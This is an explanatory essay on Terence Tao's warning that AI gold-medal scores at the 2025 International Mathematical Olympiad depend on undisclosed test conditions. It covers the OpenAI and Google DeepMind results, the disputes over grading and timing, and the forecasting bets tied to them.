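# Terence Tao's caution about AI gold-medal claims at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

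## The 2025 Olympiad and the AI scores announced after it

Terence Tao is a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal in 2006. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Between the two announcements, Tao posted a short thread on the social network Mathstodon. He warned that scores depend so heavily on test conditions that people should not simply compare AI results with each other or with the students' scores when the AI teams chose their own conditions.

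Tao became the Olympiad's youngest ever gold medallist in 1988, when Australia first hosted the contest. When Australia hosted it again in 2025, Tao attended as its Patron, as the Australian Maths Trust (2025) announced shortly before the exam.

### The exam and its medals

Each country sends up to six students to the IMO, all under 20 and not yet at university, and they take the exam individually. In 2025 they sat it on 15 and 16 July on Queensland's Sunshine Coast, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Students work with pen and paper and may not use calculators or other electronic aids. The problems, labelled P1 to P6, are usually meant to run from easiest to hardest in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day ends with its hardest problem.

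Students hand in proofs. One example is P1 from 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison reprinted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). It starts with a triangle of dots, made up of all the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. (For n = 3 there are six dots.) Exactly n different straight lines must together cover every dot. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Students must find how many of the n lines can be sunny.

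The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however large n is. A student might well guess this after trying a few small cases, but the guess alone earns little. The marks are for proving that, for any n, each of these three values is possible and no other is. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, an essay from before the exam, says that markers judge even find-the-answer problems on the rigour of the proof and give partial credit sparingly. These markers, called coordinators, agree each score with the leader of the student's team.

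Medals are awarded by rank. About half the contestants get one, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve gets gold. But everyone with the same total gets the same medal. In 2025 there were 630 contestants, so a twelfth would have been 52 or 53. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* ranks a student with 35 points 27th, so 26 students scored higher. The IMO's *Results* lists 72 golds and a cut-off of 35, so 46 students tied on 35. The organisers could therefore award 26 golds or 72, but no number in between. They chose 72, which was 11.4% of the field and the largest share since 1981.

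It seems that so many students scored 35 largely because a very good student gets that score by solving everything except P6. All three British gold medallists had the same marks, 7-7-7-7-7-0, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). The official rankings imply that only 27 students scored from 31 to 34.

The figures to use are those in the official results: 630 contestants from 110 countries and 72 golds. Other sources differ. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) gave 67 golds among 630 contestants. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) gave 641 students from 112 countries, a figure from the IMO's own statement about AI, and the Australian Maths Trust counted 635 students from 114 countries on arrival. Perhaps some students registered or travelled but did not sit the exam, which would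 explain the larger contestant counts. The figure of 67 golds has no obvious explanation and does not fit the official rankings.

Because medals go by rank, the score needed for gold varies from year to year. Since 2000 the cut-off has ranged from 24 (in 2021) to 35 (in 2005 and 2025). In 2024 it was 29, which matters for the result that set expectations for 2025.

### Formal proofs and the silver-medal score of 2024

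Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, which mix ordinary language with symbols and leave small steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof is code written in a language such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The writer states the theorem and then spells out the argument in enough detail for the program to verify every step. For example, the fact that two even numbers have an even sum becomes `Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)`, followed by instructions for deriving it.

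Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so AI developers do not need people to spend hours checking it for gaps, and a system can try a vast number of arguments and get a reliable verdict on each. But a person or program must first translate the exam question into code, and Lean cannot check whether the coded theorem matches the original question or is slightly easier. A formal system that cannot read English also needs the question coded for it, which is help that no student gets.

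In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the Olympiad problems in formal languages. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first translated the problems into languages such as Lean and afterwards translated the proofs back. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

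The computation took two to three days, while the students had nine hours. The time varied by problem. According to the company's 2024 account, which Willison quoted, the system solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. The use of human translators and the extra time were therefore public knowledge. In preliminary impressions posted on Mathstodon that summer, Tao called the result "great work" that had again shifted expectations about which challenges were within reach of AI, whether working with human help or alone.

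### The results of July 2025

A year later the results arrived over less than two weeks.

| Date (2025) | Who | Kind of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 19 July | MathArena, testing public models | Informal | No model reached bronze (19 points) |
| 19 July | OpenAI, unreleased model | Informal | 35 points |
| 21 July | Google DeepMind, advanced Gemini Deep Think | Informal | 35 points |
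| 23 July | ByteDance, Seed-Prover | Formal | 30 points |
| 28 July | Harmonic, Aristotle | Formal | Five of six problems |

MathArena tests AI models on new contest problems before the solutions can leak into training data. It tested publicly available models on the 2025 Olympiad. The best of them scored below the 19 points that earned a student bronze, and for about a day that appeared to be the best result by any AI.

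On 19 July, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental language model had scored 35. In Wei's account, which Willison quoted, the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI. The model solved P1 to P5 and gave no solution to P6. OpenAI published the five proofs but said it would not release a model this strong at mathematics for several months, so outsiders could read the proofs but not repeat the test.

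The improvement on the MathArena results was large, and the kind of task had changed too. Until then, a standard test of AI mathematics had been the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where each of the 15 answers is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a computer can mark the paper instantly. An IMO proof runs to pages and takes an expert hours to grade. This makes proofs awkward to use as a test and, more importantly, to train on, because this kind of training rewards good answers and so needs a way to identify them. Sheryl Hsu, who built the OpenAI system with Wei and Noam Brown, said in an interview for Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that earlier reasoning models had done well on tasks that, unlike proofs, are easy to verify.

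Google DeepMind announced its own score of 35 on 21 July, with full marks on the same five problems. Its 2025 model avoided most of the issues that had made the company's 2024 score hard to compare with a student's. According to Luong and Lockhart, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote informal proofs within the four-and-a-half-hour time limit, without translation to or from a formal language. IMO coordinators marked the solutions.

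A score of 35 would have placed each model behind 26 of the student contestants, level with 46 and ahead of the other 558. Five students had a perfect 42. The tie between the two companies does not show that their models were equally strong. An IMO total mostly counts whole problems, and each model solved the first five but not P6. Two models of quite different strength could both get that result if each could solve the first five problems and neither could solve P6.

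The score was also exactly at the gold cutoff. If a marker had deducted one point anywhere in the five proofs, for a skipped case or a step asserted without argument, the total would have been 34, a silver-medal score, though the mathematical achievement would have been nearly the same. Because the claim of gold depended on full marks for all five proofs, it mattered who graded them.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Harmonic, an American start-up, came next. Both had worked formally, in Lean, so their results resemble Google DeepMind's 2024 result more than its 2025 one. A proof that Lean has accepted doesn't need human markers to vouch for it, but a formal score raises questions about who put the problems into code and how long the system ran. ByteDance's 30 points would have earned a student a silver medal.

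### When Tao wrote

Tao's thread names no company, so its date matters for working out what prompted it. The post's number contains the time of posting. Mathstodon runs on the Mastodon software, and *Building an On This Day service for Mastodon* (2022) explains that the first six bytes of a Mastodon post's number are the time of posting, in milliseconds since the start of 1970, and the last two are a sequence number. Dividing the number by 65,536 and dropping the remainder therefore gives the time.

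Tao posted the thread on Mastodon at 18:55 UTC on 19 July 2025, some hours after OpenAI's announcement and two days before Google DeepMind's. The time is calculated from the post's ID, 114881418225852441, which appears in a commenter's link in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Dividing the ID by 65,536 gives the posting time in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

The same commenter read the thread as a retreat from appreciating AI to denying that anyone can compare it with people. The order of events makes that reading less likely. Tao had already written that nobody had set up an official controlled competition for AI models at this IMO, and that he hoped for one the following year. The number of that post decodes to 03:32 UTC that day, early afternoon in Queensland. The first company announcement came later, within an hour of the students receiving their medals,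 as one of the exam's graders recalled in *IMO 2025* (2025). Tao may have heard that results were on the way, but he raised the lack of controls before OpenAI had announced anything.

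## Tao's argument that test conditions decide the score

Tao argued that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a tool gets and on how people report the results. He wrote at the start of the thread that it is tempting to think of capability as one quantity, so that a given task is either within reach of current tools or out of reach.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is a strong claim, but a hypothetical case makes it easier to believe. Suppose a model finds a proof of some problem once in every thousand attempts. The problem looks far beyond the model if it runs once, but easy if the same model runs ten thousand times and someone can pick out a correct proof. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry is a milder, real example. It ran for days, and would presumably have scored less than 28 if it had stopped when the students did.

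### The team leader who helps too much

Tao used the Olympiad's format as his example. Each country's team has a leader, often a professional mathematician, who takes no part in the exam. During the exam, students may not talk to the leader or to one another. Tao then imagined seven ways to change this format.

One change to the test conditions is to give the students, for example, several days for each question. Tao added a science-fiction version in which the exam still lasts four and a half hours, but the team leader puts the students in an expensive, energy-intensive machine that speeds up time, so that months or years pass for them.

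Four other changes would help the students. The leader could rewrite the questions beforehand in a form they find easier. The leader could let them use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants such as Lean, textbooks or the internet. All six could work on the same problem together, sharing partial progress and dead ends. Or the leader could hint at good approaches and step in when a student spends too long on a bad one.

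The last two changes affect only what outsiders see. In one, all six students give their solutions to the leader, who submits the best one for each question and discards the rest. In the other, nobody on the team finds a satisfactory solution, so the leader withdraws the team and no one hears that it took part.

Whatever the leader does, any solution that reaches the markers is still technically the students' own. But Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. He concluded that, without a controlled method that the competing teams had not chosen themselves, "one should be wary of making overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons", whether between AI models or between models and students.

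Tao cautioned against "overly simplistic" comparisons. He did not say that comparison is impossible, that any company had cheated, or that the models were weak. Some readers missed this qualification almost at once. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a discussion Asher opened on the Lean community's forum, another member cited Tao as having pointed out that the comparison with human competitors is "utterly meaningless", which Tao did not claim. The mathematician Emily Riehl came closer to his argument in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), which presents Tao's point as being that what AI can do depends on how people test it.

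Tao ended by declining to comment on any self-reported competition result whose method had not been public before the competition. He later added a note that the thread was not about any single result. OpenAI's score meets both conditions, since the company arranged its own marking and described its method only afterwards. Google's score is harder to classify because official markers graded it, but Google revealed its method only when it announced the score.

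Other people called what Tao wanted "pre-registration", which means publishing the method of a test before running it. Tao did not use the word in the thread, and it covers only part of the argument. Pre-registration stops a team from hiding a bad result or deciding afterwards which rules counted, but it doesn't make the rules fair. A company could pre-register a test that gives its model a thousand attempts at each problem. To prevent this, somebody other than the competitors has to set the conditions. *IMO 2025*, written by an exam grader, recommended Tao's thread and called for public test parameters set by an arbiter from outside the AI companies.

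### How far selection and silence can move a result

Tao put no numbers on the seven changes. Two invented examples show how large the effects of the last two can be.

A student with a 50% chance of solving each of five problems has a (1/2)⁵ chance of solving all five, or about 3%. Suppose the student instead makes six independent attempts at each problem, and someone always picks out a correct attempt if there is one. The student then fails a problem only by failing all six attempts, which has a chance of (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The chance of solving all five problems rises to (63/64)⁵, or about 92%, even though the student has learned no new mathematics.

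This example makes two generous assumptions. One is that the picker never errs. Lean comes close to that for formal proofs, but a person or a model has to judge informal ones. If the picker finds a correct proof only 90% of the time when one exists, the chance of getting all five right drops to about 55%. If the picker chooses at random, it drops back to 3%. So a best-of-six score partly measures skill at judging proofs, and it matters whether the model or a mathematician on the staff does the judging.

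The other assumption is that the attempts are independent. A student who lacks the key idea for a problem will probably lack it all six times. OpenAI's experience with P6 looks like an example. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* (2025), Hsu recalled that the team spent a lot of computing on P6 and the model returned "No answer". Repeated attempts help much more with problems a student can sometimes solve than with problems beyond the student's ability. But a score of 35 required full marks on all five of the other problems, so solving those more reliably could have made a large difference.

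If ten teams each have a 10% chance of gold, the chance that all ten miss is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one wins gold about 65% of the time. If one team wins and the others withdraw silently, the public sees one entry and one gold, and can't tell that the winning team would usually fail. In July 2025, two companies reported 35 points within days of each other. Two or more of the ten teams would win gold only about 26% of the time, so silence is a weaker explanation for two golds than for one, although all of this depends on how many teams tried and how good they were.

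### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

The table compares Tao's seven changes with what each company said about its own test. OpenAI's statements come from Wei's announcement and the team's interviews with Sequoia Capital and Scientific American. Google's come mainly from Luong and Lockhart. "Test-time compute" means the computing a model does while answering, as opposed to during training.

| Tao's change | AI counterpart | OpenAI's account | Google's account | Not disclosed |
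|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Longer runs, or more computing in the same hours | Two 4.5-hour sessions; test-time compute scaled up, partly in parallel | Within the 4.5-hour limit; parallel thinking | Amount of computing; number of parallel runs |
| Rewritten questions | Translation into code, or easier wording | Official problem statements | Official problem statements | Full prompts |
| Tools and books | Code, Lean, web search, reference material | No tools or internet | No tools; a corpus of solutions to mathematics problems | Contents of Google's corpus |
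| Teamwork | Parallel runs that share results | A "multi-agent component" | Explores and combines several solutions | What the parallel runs shared |
| Hints | Advice in the prompt, or staff stepping in | Staff watched the run; no hints mentioned | General hints on IMO problems | Text of Google's hints; logs of either run |
| Best answer only | Best-of-n selection: many attempts, one submitted | Not stated | Combines solutions before answering | Number of full attempts; who or what chose |
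| Silent withdrawal | Failures never published | Five proofs and no answer to P6 | Five solved problems | What either would have done with a poor score |

The commenter who read the thread as a retreat from appreciating AI also argued that most of Tao's issues did not apply to OpenAI's entry. Unless OpenAI was lying, the commenter wrote, it had not rewritten the questions, provided tools, intervened during the run or picked answers by hand.

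The commenter's points about the questions and the tools seem to be right, and they also apply to Google. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* (2025) reported that Gemini had no external tools either.

The claims about intervening and picking answers go beyond what OpenAI announced. Wei wrote that the model had worked under the same rules as the students, but did not say how many attempts it made or how it chose a final one. Wei later told Sequoia Capital that he had followed the model's partial progress during the run and checked proofs by hand as well as sending them to the graders. Brown, who could not follow the mathematics, said he could still tell how confident the model was because it wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it was not.

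None of this suggests that anyone gave the model a hint or threw away a proof that looked wrong. But staff could see how the run was going, and outsiders have no log to check. In OpenAI's favour, the team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs to make them easier to read, but published the originals for transparency.

The objection also leaves out three of the seven changes: time, teamwork and silent withdrawal. The first two come closest to what OpenAI says it did. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had scaled up parallel computing, with a multi-agent component, but he would not go into much detail about the techniques. In a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, Brown called the computing "very expensive" but declined to give an amount.

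Running many copies of a program at once is very nearly the same as using Tao's time machine. A limit of four and a half hours firmly restricts how much one student can think, but it hardly restricts a program that can run in many copies. For example, a thousand copies (an invented number, since neither company gave a real one) would do 4,500 hours of work in that time, which would take one copy about six months without a break. A member of the Lean forum made the same complaint in the discussion that Asher began, saying that nine hours of computing means little if you don't know how much energy it used.

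Google disclosed that it gave its model more help, including a corpus of solutions and some general tips. In Tao's analogy, the corpus resembles a textbook and the tips resemble advice from the team leader. Luong and Lockhart wrote that Gemini had "access" to the corpus, which leaves it unclear whether the model could consult it during the exam or had only learned from it beforehand. Students may study solutions before the exam but may not consult them during it.

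Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that a Deep Think system without the IMO material or the special instructions could get the same score, according to The Decoder. If so, that would remove much of the worry about hints and textbooks in Google's case. His claim would be more convincing if it came with the number of runs and the proofs.

OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin likewise said that the company had used no IMO-specific context. In the discussion that Asher opened, Andy Jiang pointed out that general training methods can still produce a specialised model, as when AlphaGo Zero used general techniques to learn Go. This is a reasonable doubt about how far the result extends beyond mathematics, but it has little to do with Tao's list, which covers the exam and not preparation for it. Leaving preparation out seems right, because the Olympiad does not limit how students train, and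 many of them have worked through years of old problems.

The objection holds for rewritten questions and tools but fails for time and teamwork, at least if parallel computing counts. The public record is not enough to tell whether it holds for hints and selection. Nor can anyone rule out silent withdrawal by looking at an entry that succeeded. According to Brown, about two months before the exam a colleague at OpenAI put the chance of gold at less than one in three. Brown was willing to bet the other way, but a miss was clearly possible. The public heard about the test only after it had gone well, and it is not known whether OpenAI would have announced a score of 20.

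Another reader replied to the objection by saying that Tao was trying to change the field's standards, beginning with pre-registration so that people would not hear only about successes. On this reading, the thread was not specifically a criticism of OpenAI. The commenter who had objected answered, fairly, that the timing made OpenAI the obvious target. Still, Tao's added note supports the other reader's interpretation. So does his list, because a rule against a form of help is sensible even if one entrant didn't use that help.

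### The same requests in June

Two other mathematicians had asked for similar rules three weeks earlier, before there were any results to defend or belittle. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, posted on 28 June 2025, Jiang (2025) invited members of the Lean forum to discuss how AI systems might do that July. Joseph Myers, a coordinator at the 2025 exam, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, both replied with conditions for a proper test.

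Myers wanted official coordinators to mark informal proofs, and also wanted a rule about repeated attempts. Under this rule, an AI that tried a problem many times would have to select which work to submit, and submit about as much as a human might. People could not choose the best of 100 attempts for it. Buzzard also complained about teams picking one solution out of a hundred.

Buzzard also worried about formal entries, because the AI teams were free to translate the questions into code themselves and might try several versions until they found one on which the machine could make progress. This is a form of the question rewriting Tao described, and it is hard to detect because every version may be a correct translation. Buzzard had emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean version of the problems, but had heard nothing back. Myers agreed that a fair comparison between formal systems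 needed a single standard version.

Myers' rule is more lenient than Riehl's view, because it allows a model several attempts if the model itself chooses which one to submit. Riehl noted that models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest, and compared this to several students working separately and then meeting to choose one answer. Riehl therefore considered a direct comparison with a student not entirely fair.

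Myers' version seems easier to apply. Students also try several approaches and hand in the one that works, and it is hard to say where one attempt by a program ends and the next begins. But a model could follow the rule and still make a million attempts, so a fair comparison would also need a limit on computing, or at least a published figure for how much the model used.

Buzzard also worried that nobody knew who would enter, or who would keep quiet after doing badly. In the same discussion Patrick Massot, another forum member, passed on that the AlphaProof team at Google DeepMind was not interested in competing in 2025, because gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot added that this could be a bluff, and Google did enter in the end, with a different system. But a company that reasons this way has every incentive to take the test privately and publish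 only a gold. In its closing statement, which a member posted in Jiang's thread, the IMO said that "a selection of AI companies" had privately tested their models on the problems, but did not say how many companies.

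## The disputes over timing, marking and official status

The IMO asked the AI companies that cooperated with it to publish their results on 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. OpenAI published on the evening of the ceremony, and Google DeepMind two days later. The dispute that followed began over manners but also raised the questions of who had marked the proofs and what the IMO had vouched for.

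### When the companies could publish

Noam Brown defended OpenAI by saying it had done what the IMO asked. In posts that Willison collected, Brown wrote that the company spoke beforehand to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI then announced its result at about 1 am Pacific time, which was 6 pm in Queensland. Brown added that nobody had ever requested a later date.

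A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* had heard a different account from a friend, that the IMO asked AI companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony and OpenAI didn't even wait for the ceremony. The week roughly fits the Reuters report, but the claim about the ceremony is probably wrong. The post ID of Wei's announcement on X gives its time as 07:50 UTC, or 5:50 pm in Queensland. Two critics of the timing also support Brown on this point. The exam grader who wrote *IMO 2025* placed the announcement after the medals, and Joseph Myers objected that it came before the closing party, not before the ceremony.

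Myers had talked about it at that party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General. With van Huffel's agreement, Myers then posted in the forum discussion that Jiang had opened in June. Myers wrote that the general view among the coordinators and the jury (the team leaders, meeting as a body) was that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the event, when attention belonged to the students. Coordinators generally thought that companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. Myers said this was not a statement from the IMO or its board.

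These accounts can all be true if one board member asked OpenAI to wait for the ceremony while the IMO asked the cooperating companies, which apparently did not include OpenAI, to wait until 28 July. In that case, OpenAI kept its word, but it had not joined the arrangement through which it would have heard the stricter request.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the request more broadly, writing on X that Google had held back because the IMO board originally wanted "all AI labs" to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had had their acclaim. This was a fairly plain criticism of OpenAI, although it doesn't show that OpenAI had received the request. Google did not wait until 28 July either. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, told Reuters that the IMO let the cooperating companies publish on Monday 21 July. Presumably there was little left to protect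 once OpenAI had gone first. Harmonic published on the original date.

The custom was looser in 2024. Oliver Nash worked on Google DeepMind's entry that year and has since left the company. He recalled in a second forum discussion, Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), that the team had promised to share nothing until the competition was over. OpenAI would have narrowly met that standard.

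Besides being courteous, waiting would have given experts more time to check the claims before newspapers reported them. Myers had predicted in June that companies in a hurry might announce while many of the people best able to comment were busy at the Olympiad or travelling home from Australia.

Brown also explained why OpenAI had no official marking. About two months before his posts, the IMO had emailed the company about taking part in a formal version of the contest that used Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown wrote that the IMO never offered it that option. He similarly told Sequoia Capital that the team avoided Lean because its priority was general-purpose reasoning.

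This is a reasonable but partial excuse. Google got coordinators to look at informal proofs, and Myers had written in June that any developer wanting an independent assessment should already have been talking to the organisers, so OpenAI could have asked. But the IMO's plans seem to have been hard to follow even for people close to them. In late June, weeks after the email to OpenAI, Myers knew of no plan for a standard Lean version of the problems. A company invited to a Lean event might well have concluded that the IMO did not want informal proofs.

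### Who marked the proofs

The IMO marks students' work by a process called coordination. Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance and was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, described the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025).

Each problem has its own group of coordinators, who first try the problem themselves and then write a marking scheme that sets out what each kind of partial progress is worth. They have not yet seen any students' scripts, so they have to guess which mistakes will turn up. After the exam, the coordinators and the team leaders read the scripts separately and then meet to agree the scores. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators try to give the same mark for the same work in every script. vEnhance found these meetings much friendlier than the common joke that leaders are defence attorneys and coordinators are prosecutors would suggest.

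In 2025 vEnhance marked P3, which asks for the smallest constant that satisfies a certain condition. The group of markers spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that, as far as vEnhance could tell, no script needed, but it had not planned for a student whose constant was slightly too low because of a small, fixable slip. The marking scheme was also harsh, and several times vEnhance had to call over the problem captain, who leads the group, to assure a team leader that it really was that strict.

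Myers said that leaders are good at finding points in vague remarks, which coordinators are good at refusing to award. Myers expected AI researchers to try to find points in their models' output in the same way. Myers therefore wanted AI proofs to be officially marked under the same confidential scheme as students' work, by coordinators who had marked students' answers to the same problem.

OpenAI instead had former medallists mark its proofs. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the company hired them from outside, and that the three who graded each proof all judged it correct. Former medallists know what a full solution looks like, and all three would have had to accept any doubtful step. But OpenAI chose them, and they presumably had neither the confidential marking scheme nor students' scripts for comparison. Myers did not think any of the 91 coordinators in Queensland had assessed OpenAI's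 proofs.

A complete, clearly written proof should get seven points from any competent marker, with or without a marking scheme. The scheme matters when a proof has a small gap, because it determines how many points to deduct, if any. OpenAI's proofs were public but oddly written, and Wei himself called their style "a little atrocious". One member of the Lean forum could not understand them and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Jiang skimmed some of them and found the mathematics quite clear, but did not check it.

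Small doubts about each proof add up, because a score of 35 left no room for deductions. If each of the five proofs independently had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of getting full marks from a strict coordinator, the chance of full marks on all five would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. So a reader could be nearly sure that each proof was essentially right and still have some doubt about the gold-medal score.

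Google DeepMind had a stronger claim. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the company was among the first group to have its results "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators", who used the same criteria as for students. Dolinar backed the score in the same post and said the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

The grader who wrote *IMO 2025* objected to the word "official". At the dinner right after the closing ceremony, employees of a different AI company from the one that had just made its announcement brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader argued that consulting one or two coordinators is very different from marking through channels endorsed by all the officials, including those who led the problem setting and coordination. The grader therefore called claims of official grading "misrepresentations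 at best".

The grader did not name the company with the laptops, so the story may not be about Google. An individual grader also might not have known about a separate arrangement between Google and the IMO's leadership. The objection is still relevant because Google's post omits how many coordinators marked each proof, whether they had also marked students' work on that problem, and whether they met to compare notes. Google's marking was official in the sense that the IMO's president publicly confirmed the score, but it is much less clear that the proofs went through the same process as a student's script.

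### What the IMO vouched for

The IMO's closing statement of 19 July, reproduced in Jiang's June thread, described a fringe event at which AI companies had shown their latest work to students. The statement also quoted Dolinar, who said the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind AI results, including the amount of computing, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it.

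Two days later, Google's announcement quoted Dolinar confirming that the company had reached "the much-desired milestone" of a gold-medal score. But the announcement ends with a disclaimer that makes the same distinction as the IMO's statement. According to Luong and Lockhart, the IMO had confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but its review did not validate Google's "system, processes, or underlying model".

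The two statements are consistent because whether a proof is correct is a separate question from how it was produced. A coordinator can read a proof and judge whether it is right, but can't tell from the page whether the model produced it on the first attempt, on the ten-thousandth, or after a hint from a member of staff. The proof would deserve the same seven points in each case. Nearly all the altered test conditions on Tao's list concern what the IMO said it could not check. Official marking therefore answers the worry that a company has marked its own model too generously, but it doesn't supply the controlled method that Tao wanted.

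Readers could easily miss the distinction. Google used the word "officially" in its headline about the model achieving gold-medal standard, but put the disclaimer at the end, below several paragraphs of acknowledgements. Reuters opened its report by writing that both companies said their models had "won gold medals", which only students can do.

Some of the confusion arose because no rules had been agreed before the exam. Buzzard had complained in June that the process was going on behind closed doors, although science is supposed to be reproducible, and had been nervous about "possible chaos" in July. The IMO invited the companies and confirmed a score without publishing a procedure, so outsiders had to work out for themselves what its confirmation meant. It was not obliged to run a test for AI companies, however, and its main job that week was to look after 630 students.

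### How the bets came out

Buzzard also worried that people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion". Several forecasts depended on the IMO Grand Challenge, an older public challenge to build an AI that could win gold, and he expected people to ask him whether a system had met it.

The best-known forecast was a bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in November 2021 about how soon an AI would win gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%, that an AI built before the exam would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 under the Grand Challenge's time controls. The stake was reputation. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, log₂(16/8), for having given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none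 did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

If an AI won gold and Christiano lost the bet, he thought he might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to about 40%. So it mattered what counted as a gold, and the Grand Challenge's conditions did not fit well because they required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the exam. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by his estimate only for whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

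Before the 2025 exam, Christiano therefore wrote detailed rules for conceding, which appear in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, a forecasting site where people mostly bet with play money. The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. Only complete solutions earned credit. Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, and did not want to quibble over six points or seven.

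These rules come closer to what Tao asked for than anything the companies published, because someone outside the competition wrote them before the results were known. They are also more lenient than Tao might like, since they set no limit on computing power and let any number of companies try, with one success enough to settle the bet. Those terms are sensible for a bet on whether any AI could do it, but they would be a poor way to compare two models or find out how reliably one of them reaches 35. Christiano also had to take the companies' word for most of what happened during the run.

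Shortly before the exam, Manifold gave a 45% chance of a yes. An acknowledgement from either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky was enough to resolve the market to yes. A reader reported under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that it had done so "with Paul confirming", which meant Yudkowsky had won the bet.

Other markets on seemingly the same question produced different answers. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no on 29 July because it required a model that people outside the company could already use. A real-money Polymarket market, listed in Struct's *ai wins math olympiad in 2025*, had a volume of about $1 million. It would pay "yes" only if the Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a contest for open-source models, showed that an AI had won. The latest trades that Struct lists priced "no" at up to 99.9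 cents on the dollar, so traders were almost certain that the July results would not count. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and the trading firm XTX Markets as outside judges. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) included the open-source condition in the question itself.

The difference had confused traders before the exam. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one trader pointed out that real-money markets put the chance at about 30%, while Manifold had it at 70%. Another suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If that is right, much of the gap reflected different rules for what counted as a gold rather than different views of how good the models would be.

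## How much the results showed without controlled conditions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Tao shortly after Google's announcement. He accepted Tao's objections and agreed that a result is hard to interpret when a company hasn't disclosed the conditions. But he compared Tao's response to marking a talking horse's grammar, because he thought the news was that AI could solve Olympiad problems at all and was improving quickly.

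### The case that the conditions hardly mattered

Mowshowitz thought it was enough to know that the models had no internet access or outside tools. The remaining unknowns could change the ranking of two similar models or move a score within a fairly narrow band, but they could not account for five correct proofs of new and difficult problems.

Mowshowitz also defended parallel computing. A company can run many copies of a model on real work, so he saw no more reason to forbid it in an exam than to forbid a student from firing many neurons at once. He had no objection to a separate category with limited computing. His argument works well for judging what AI can do for somebody willing to pay. It is less useful for judging what a model can do on an ordinary budget, and he himself was 80% confident that OpenAI's run had cost over $1 million.

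His last argument used Tao's own analogy. He argued that if 99.99% of high-school students were given every aid on Tao's list except proof assistants, internet searches and hints clear enough to give them the first point, almost all of them would still score zero.

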